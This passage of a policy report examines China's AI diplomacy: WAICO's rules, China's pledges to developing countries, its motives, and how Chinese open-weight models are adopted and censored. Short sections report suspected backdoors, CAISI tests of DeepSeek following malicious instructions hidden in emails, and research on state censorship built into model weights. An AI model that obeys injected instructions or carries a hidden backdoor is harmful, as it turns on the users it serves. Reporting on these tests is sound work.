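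The drawbacks of joining the organisation may grow. Stanciuc writes that Washington was drafting a letter in August to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. Chinese officials say that membership does not affect a country's cooperation with others and places no unnecessary limits on its AI development, according to *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. If the United States makes countries choose, however, the drawbacks of membership will depend on Washington rather than on the agreement.

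### Powers, votes and money

WAICO deals only with civilian AI, according to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis of the agreement. Its functions include matching members that need technology with members that can supply it, cooperating on capacity-building, encouraging open-source development, and coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards. Any state may apply, and members must give at least a year's notice before leaving.

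People interested in WAICO disagree about which of its functions matters most. Xinhua put capacity-building first among three priorities, ahead of matching supply with demand and supporting the UN. The RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, six of whose members signed in July, listed common technical standards first in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Standards could have a more lasting effect, because a country that adopts one tends to keep buying equipment that fits it.

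A Council of all members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. Two-thirds of the members must attend for a decision to count. The Council seeks consensus first, but if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend and 14 votes would be enough. (Magliveras gives 13, but two-thirds of 20 is about 13.3.) With 38 members, the figures rise to 26 and 18. These rules give China no veto, so it could lose a vote. They also mean that fewer than half of the members could adopt a decision that the others dislike.

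It is less certain how far such a decision would bind anyone. Magliveras thinks WAICO could issue legally binding principles without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find it hard to ignore them. But WAICO's functions under the agreement are mostly to coordinate, share and build consensus, and China has been recruiting members by assuring them that they will not face unnecessary constraints. Imposing rules at the start would break that assurance, so WAICO is much more likely to issue voluntary guidelines in its first years.

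Members will pay annual dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The scale has ten contribution classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. WAICO's Council may also take a country's income into account, so Lesotho should pay very little. Companies, individuals and other governments may also contribute if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. That condition will matter if the donors are firms that hope to sell AI to the members.

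The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, in the Standing Committee's decision (2026). Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said China was the first country to do so. WAICO therefore still needed two more ratifications, nearly four months after Xinhua had announced it in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) reports that Guo also promised to turn WAICO into a working body and to focus on practical cooperation with the Global South.

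The low threshold lets work begin early, but if only three countries ratified, two of them would be enough to hold a meeting and take decisions for the whole organisation. Magliveras warns that WAICO would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement, and that its future would be in doubt unless many others also ratified.

### Whether WAICO competes with the UN

China has consistently said that AI governance should run through the UN, but it then founded WAICO, an organisation outside the UN. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026), which summarises a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as an effort to shape technology governance outside the UN system.

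Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, argues against WAICO in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS. He says China uses the language of multilateralism to justify parallel institutions that it leads. In his view, WAICO can succeed without replacing the UN, because it can train officials and set standards until Chinese approaches look normal, and its members can then promote those approaches elsewhere. Caster objects most to the approaches themselves, which he believes favour state control of information over human rights.

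Chinese officials reply that WAICO supports the UN. They point to the UN Charter, the Global Digital Compact annexed to the Pact for the Future, and the agreement's clause on convergence with UN work. Zhou called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. António Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua, described WAICO as a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. He added that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that every nation needs a say.

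Guterres's presence makes it hard to call WAICO hostile to the UN. But every country has a seat at the Global Dialogue, whereas a country has to join WAICO and the Council has to admit it. Some overlap is also unavoidable, because both organisations need the attention of the same few ministry officials in capitals such as Lusaka or Vientiane. The fairest test would be whether WAICO shares its training materials and technical work with countries that have not joined, since the UN could then use them too.

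Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO so far looks like a container for AI projects that China was already running with individual countries, and that it is vague in a similar way to other recent Chinese initiatives. Blablová considers it a mistake to start by treating WAICO as a body for setting norms. If Blablová is right, WAICO threatens the UN less than Caster fears and offers its members less than China suggests.

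### The pledges of July 2026

Xi made three specific promises when he opened WAIC in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. It will develop AI application centres with six groupings: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. It will also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI weather-warning system.

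The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year, or about eight per country if spread evenly over 130 developing countries. If China kept all the places for the 37 other members of WAICO, each would get about 27. Eight people a year would add little to a country's workforce, but eight trained officials a year could staff a small AI regulator within a few years if they stay in public service. The length of the courses matters as much as the number of places, since a two-week seminar and a master's degree could each count as one place.

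China's offer of 5,000 places is small by its own standards. At a summit with African leaders in September 2024, Xi promised 60,000 training places for Africa alone, in all subjects, over three years. That same month, Google announced a $120 million fund for AI education and training around the world. China's 5,000 places would have to cost $24,000 each to match Google's fund, which is possible for a degree but unlikely for a seminar. The comparison is rough because Google announced a sum of money and China a number of places. Both are also training people who may become their customers.

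The six centres are the hardest promise to judge because Xinhua's account gives no budgets, staff numbers or opening dates. China could keep its promise whether a centre is a laboratory with its own computers or an office that organises conferences. The groupings also overlap, so Egypt, for example, could deal with centres for the Arab League, the African Union and BRICS.

MAZU is the most concrete of the three, because outsiders can count the countries that use it and compare its warnings with the storms and floods that follow. It also suits places with little compute, because a weather service can use forecasts made elsewhere. But a forecast saves lives only if the warning reaches people in time, which takes phone coverage, local weather stations and officials the public trusts. If China supplies only the software, the poorest countries will probably gain least.

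There is little independent evidence so far that China has delivered what it announced. Yao and colleagues cover in part of their WAIC report how China has recently treated AI as an international public good, but the Chinese government sponsors that conference. Blablová, who has no such tie, accepts that China already works on AI with many countries in the Global South, but considers it unclear whether the July announcements will lead to real projects. The five-year training programme has barely begun, so it is too early to call it a failure. China could make the programme much easier to assess by publishing each year how many people attended, from which countries and for how long.

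## What China gains, and what its partners gain and risk

Critics of the inclusion argument mainly object that it serves China, which could gain support at the UN, customers for its technology, influence over technical standards and allies against US export controls. They rarely deny that poorer countries need help with AI. China could have all four motives, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

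### Votes, customers, standards and chips

The diplomatic motive is plausible but hard to document. Basu (2026) predicted in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, that China would use WAICO to win support at the UN for AI rules that entrench state control. Michael Caster has a similar concern. The essay came out two months before countries signed WAICO's founding agreement.

The plan for AI in Africa that Chinese and African leaders launched in September 2024 comes closest to an open exchange between China and its partners. The African Union accepted China's approach to AI security in return for help with AI capacity, according to *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns, paid for the report.

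The commercial motive is much better documented. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) explains that Alibaba gives away its Qwen models partly to attract customers to Alibaba Cloud. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K3 model but requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Diplomats also help find customers. Colville and colleagues found that only Chinese companies had presented AI products to the Group of Friends that China and Zambia lead at the UN.

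Some Chinese writers openly describe technical standards as a source of influence. Liu, in *China's AI Gambit*, compares AI with TCP/IP, the protocols that carry internet traffic, and argues that China can gain influence by exporting models along with the standards built into them. Exporting models could also help China export chips. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model with a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had a later DeepSeek model running on their hardware the day it was released. But Sharma notes that moving a Chinese model to US chips still takes only days, and China is too short of chips to export many soon.

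There is less direct evidence that China is recruiting partners against the export controls. *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, suggests a more practical benefit, which is that cooperation gives Chinese developers varied data and places to test their models. This makes up for some of what they lose under the controls. China's complaint about discrimination would also be more persuasive if Brazil and Malaysia joined in, and the US licensing rule of November 2026 gives them a reason to.

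Chinese scholars who defend the policy don't deny that China benefits. Zha (2026) describes the policy's core aim as mutual economic opportunity through trade and investment, and says China's development initiatives deliver public goods. Zha sees China as a partner to developing countries, not a locomotive pulling them along. Zha and the critics therefore agree about much of China's motive but disagree about whether it counts against the policy.

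### Di Dongsheng's strategy for the "intermediate countries"

The bluntest Chinese statement of the strategic case is *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by Di Dongsheng that a Renmin University monthly published in September 2025. Di is a professor at the university, in Beijing, and often exchanges views with government officials, but the essay gives his own opinion, not official policy.

Di compares China's open models to Mao Zedong's civil war strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", which meant building strength in rural areas before attacking the centres of power. In this comparison, American AI companies hold the cities. By letting other countries "hitch a free ride", China wins over their developers and undermines the American companies' hopes of a monopoly.

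More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and Di expects AI to improve faster in the country whose systems learn from their data and earn money from them. Di therefore recommends that China use state subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to spread its AI, including driverless cars, medical systems and even military systems. Di says China should do this with a "land-grabbing" mentality and accept losses if necessary.

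Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, wrote the introduction to the English translation. She interprets the essay as a call to join a "land and data grab" for commercial and geopolitical influence, which she says is already starting. She also asks whether Washington's move towards spreading American AI abroad might inadvertently help Chinese competitors.

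Some of China's actions fit Di's advice. The provincial government of Guangxi, which borders Vietnam, invested 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in an AI centre near Kuala Lumpur with a Malaysian company, Zetrix, according to The Wire China. But Di also wants Chinese developers to keep giving their models away, and Alibaba has made its latest Qwen models closed and charges for access. Di's plan requires companies to lose money for national strategy, which they may not want to do for long.

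Di's essay should also interest the countries Di calls "intermediate", because Di treats them mainly as territory for two great powers to win. They would benefit from low prices while the powers competed for them, but Di does not discuss what would happen to prices after one side won.

### How widely people use Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models are popular with developers. Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. These are worldwide totals, and one developer can download a model many times.

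Usage figures by country mostly cover DeepSeek. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek is used two to four times as much in Africa as in other regions. Its market share is 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. American AI services are hard to get in Cuba, so its figure is a poor guide to the rest of Latin America. Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's success in Africa to its free chatbot and to promotion with partners such as Huawei. The estimates probably miss most copies of DeepSeek's models that companies run on their own servers.

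Adoption of Chinese AI in Southeast Asia is mixed. A Singaporean entrepreneur told The Wire China that about half of the city's AI developers were testing both Chinese and Western models, while the rest used only Western ones. In Indonesia, a partner of Huawei's cloud business had signed up 60 to 80 clients, but only ten were interested in AI models. An employee of a large Chinese technology company compared the company's AI efforts in Indonesia to "dropping an ice cube in a hotpot". An Indonesian researcher who worked with students at ten universities found that they relied mainly on ChatGPT.

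### A Ugandan model built on Qwen

Sunflower, a pair of language models for Uganda, shows what an open-weight model can do for a partner country. The Ugandan developer Sunbird AI built the pair on Alibaba's Qwen 3. Developers of leading models neglect most of Africa's more than 2,000 languages because they favour those with the most speakers. The paper *Sunflower* (2026) reports that the Sunflower models have the best comprehension so far of most Ugandan languages. Uganda's Ministry of ICT expects them to help farmers, students and nurses who speak languages such as Ateso, Acholi and Lugbara.

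Sunbird AI publishes the smaller Sunflower model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. Sunbird did not need an agreement with the Chinese government to use the free weights, but it had to supply the language data and engineers itself.

Chinese models are not always the cheapest. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for the same results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). But for a project like Sunflower, permission to retrain and keep the model may matter more than the price of each answer. Sunbird could not have done this with GPT-5 mini, because OpenAI does not publish its weights.

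### Data security on a local computer

DeepSeek's own chatbot sends users' questions to a Chinese company, which might have to share them with the Chinese government. Running the model's weights on a local computer removes that risk, as long as the software around the model does not send data elsewhere. To prevent that, a ministry could disconnect the computer from the internet.

US officials also fear that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that nobody has supported this with solid evidence. Sharma finds no publicly confirmed case in which China used a backdoor in Huawei equipment for espionage. This is somewhat reassuring, although a well-hidden backdoor would be hard to find.

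Ordinary security flaws are better documented, and running a model locally does not remove them. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task. Such instructions might be hidden in an email the model has to summarise. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it is not a neutral judge of Chinese products. Its tests are still useful to a government deciding whether to let a model handle official correspondence.

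### Censorship that travels with the model

Some political censorship is built into the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected questions on subjects that are sensitive in China and removed any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe. They found about 10,000 that R1 censored. In 97% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. It refused openly in the other 3%. The censorship persisted when people ran R1 privately. Because the researchers kept only the censored questions, their results do not show how often an ordinary user would encounter censorship.

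In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models political requests that differed only in their setting. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China than when it was a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. A Kenyan who wants help with a petition in Nairobi should therefore get fewer refusals than someone planning one in Beijing.

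The language of the question also matters. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. But Colville and colleagues got worse results in Malay and Indonesian from NurAI, an assistant for Muslim users that Zetrix built on a DeepSeek model. Asked in either language about China's international reputation, NurAI gave only positive answers. In English it gave a balanced answer about Taiwan's history, but it reverted to the official Chinese position when the question contained a stray apostrophe.

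Developers can remove at least some of this censorship. CTGT, an American company, trained a new model on a DeepSeek model's answers and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions. Albergotti reports that the new model did not inherit the censorship. The result covers only one pair of models, and many small developers could not afford to repeat the work.

Local control can also produce local censorship. Colville and colleagues found that models Indian companies built on DeepSeek refused to discuss Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. A model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen would not discuss the country's alleged abuses in prisons in Yemen. An open-weight model gives power to whoever runs it, which may be a government with reasons to limit criticism.

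This matters little for many uses. A farmer asking Sunflower about a cassava disease is unlikely to raise Taiwan, but a school or newspaper would have good reason to test the model before using it.

### Surveillance systems

China also exports camera networks, and open weights do not reduce their risks. Researchers at Britain's Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network examined 11 African countries whose governments had spent more than $2 billion on Chinese surveillance technology. Nigeria alone had spent over $470 million on facial recognition and number-plate readers, according to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026).

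Governments bought the systems for public safety but, the researchers found, frequently used them to monitor opposition politicians, peaceful dissidents and human rights activists. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese companies had supplied all 11 countries. The African governments chose to buy the systems and decided how to use them, so they share the responsibility. But China can present such a sale as cooperation with a developing country even when that country's citizens are worse off as a result.

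### Dependence on the next version

A local copy protects its owner from being cut off today but doesn't supply next year's model. Sharma considers this the main danger. A country that has trained its engineers on Chinese models and built its public services around them may find it expensive to leave, even though the original download was free.

She compares this with Ethiopia's telephone network. In 2006 ZTE, a Chinese state-controlled company, offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build it, without asking the government to open its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But officials awarded enormous contracts without competition, and the loan took over a decade to repay. Ethiopia eventually divided the follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power. Both the growth of the network and the loss of bargaining power are relevant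 to AI.

Partners do not yet depend heavily on Chinese models. Sunbird also has a tutoring model built on Google's Gemma, and Southeast Asian developers have deliberately combined American and Chinese models. The supply of free Chinese models is uncertain, partly because of Alibaba's move to closed models. Sharma also reports that Beijing is considering export controls on the weights of the most advanced Chinese models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025), warns that the Chinese government might not keep supporting open-weight development.

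### What the United States offers

The United States is openly competing with China for the same customers and for influence over standards, though it says less about fairness. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by the Hudson Institute, says the country must "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". At the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said he wanted the world to use American technology at every level, starting with chips.

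The American product is better in many ways. CAISI estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, and US companies can supply far more chips. American cloud companies already support many African projects. But American companies' best models are mostly closed, so they offer less to a customer who wants to keep and modify a model. Sharma writes that US laboratories treat open models as a side project and that the government's export programmes have mostly not been put into practice. She makes an exception for Nvidia, which helps foreign governments build their own AI systems because it wants to sell them chips.

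American policy has also been hard to predict. The United States limited much of the world's access to AI chips in January 2025, withdrew those limits in May, and then added the licensing rule in November 2026. A government planning a data centre would have had to change its plans several times.

The two powers differ more on international rules. The Trump administration does not want international regulation to slow American companies. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the priority was to win the AI race and treated safety concerns as a hindrance. Basu writes that the US plan's diplomatic section is limited to countering Chinese influence in governance bodies. The United States has also left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build digital skills. That makes it easier for China to look like the power that wants to include developing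 countries, whatever its plans for the rules.

DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road* (2026) advises democracies to compete with concrete offers of finance, infrastructure and training that suit the partner government's priorities. The advice is sensible, and it implies that China has identified real demand.

### Partners that deal with both powers

Few partner governments want to choose a side. Lee Chee Leong of the University of Malaya says Malaysia hopes to build one AI ecosystem led by the United States and another led by China, and to profit from both. Its 2026 budget names Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but no Chinese companies, as the main companies in its AI infrastructure and education programmes. Yet its deputy communications minister announced in 2025 that Malaysia would run DeepSeek on Huawei chips as a "sovereign" model. The trade ministry disowned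 the project within days, amid US pressure.

Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told The Wire China that an agreement with Alibaba and Huawei would attract unwelcome attention from American officials. Malaysia's freedom to deal with both China and the United States therefore has limits, which Washington enforced in this case.

Companies are also pragmatic. Foong Chee Mun heads YTL AI Labs, a Malaysian company that trained its models on Nvidia chips and learns from Chinese laboratories' published research. He likes open models because they are "something that you can control". In Jakarta, Christian Guntur Lebang of the think tank Lab45 says Indonesian developers consider Anthropic's Claude better but "will always pick the cheapest one". The head of a Nigerian start-up that builds on DeepSeek praised its low cost and flexibility and said it helped keep data under local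 control.

Using Chinese technology has not led Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines to copy Chinese rules. MP-IDSA notes that all three have taken part in the Digital Silk Road, China's programme for building digital infrastructure abroad, but draw on their own traditions and on EU and UN norms when they regulate. Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not explicitly endorsed China's AI diplomacy or its new institutions. WAICO has grown since then, so part of that judgement is out of date. But many of its members also buy American technology, so membership is weak evidence of loyalty to China.

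### Whether self-interest makes the argument insincere

China's interests are a good reason to check its claims, but they do not make the claims false. A handful of companies own most of the world's AI compute, whether or not Xi gains by saying so. Sunflower is equally useful to a nurse in Soroti whether Alibaba published Qwen out of generosity or to sell cloud services. Even Colville and colleagues, among the sharpest critics of China's AI strategy, say its cheap, open models are in many ways "a boon for developing nations".

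Chinese leaders may be sincere even though the argument serves China's interests, since people often believe what suits them. The State Council, China's cabinet, repeated the line about rich countries and rich people in its AI Plus policy, which mainly addresses officials at home. This is modest evidence that the line is more than a slogan for foreigners, although Chinese officials also repeat slogans to each other.

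China's motives matter for predicting what it will do next. A supplier that profits from sharing will probably continue without supervision, but may stop when sharing is no longer profitable. Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on model weights, which would be a good test of this. If China adopted them, developers in Kampala could keep the Chinese models they already had but would lose access to the newest ones, which is the kind of exclusion Xi warned about in Rio.
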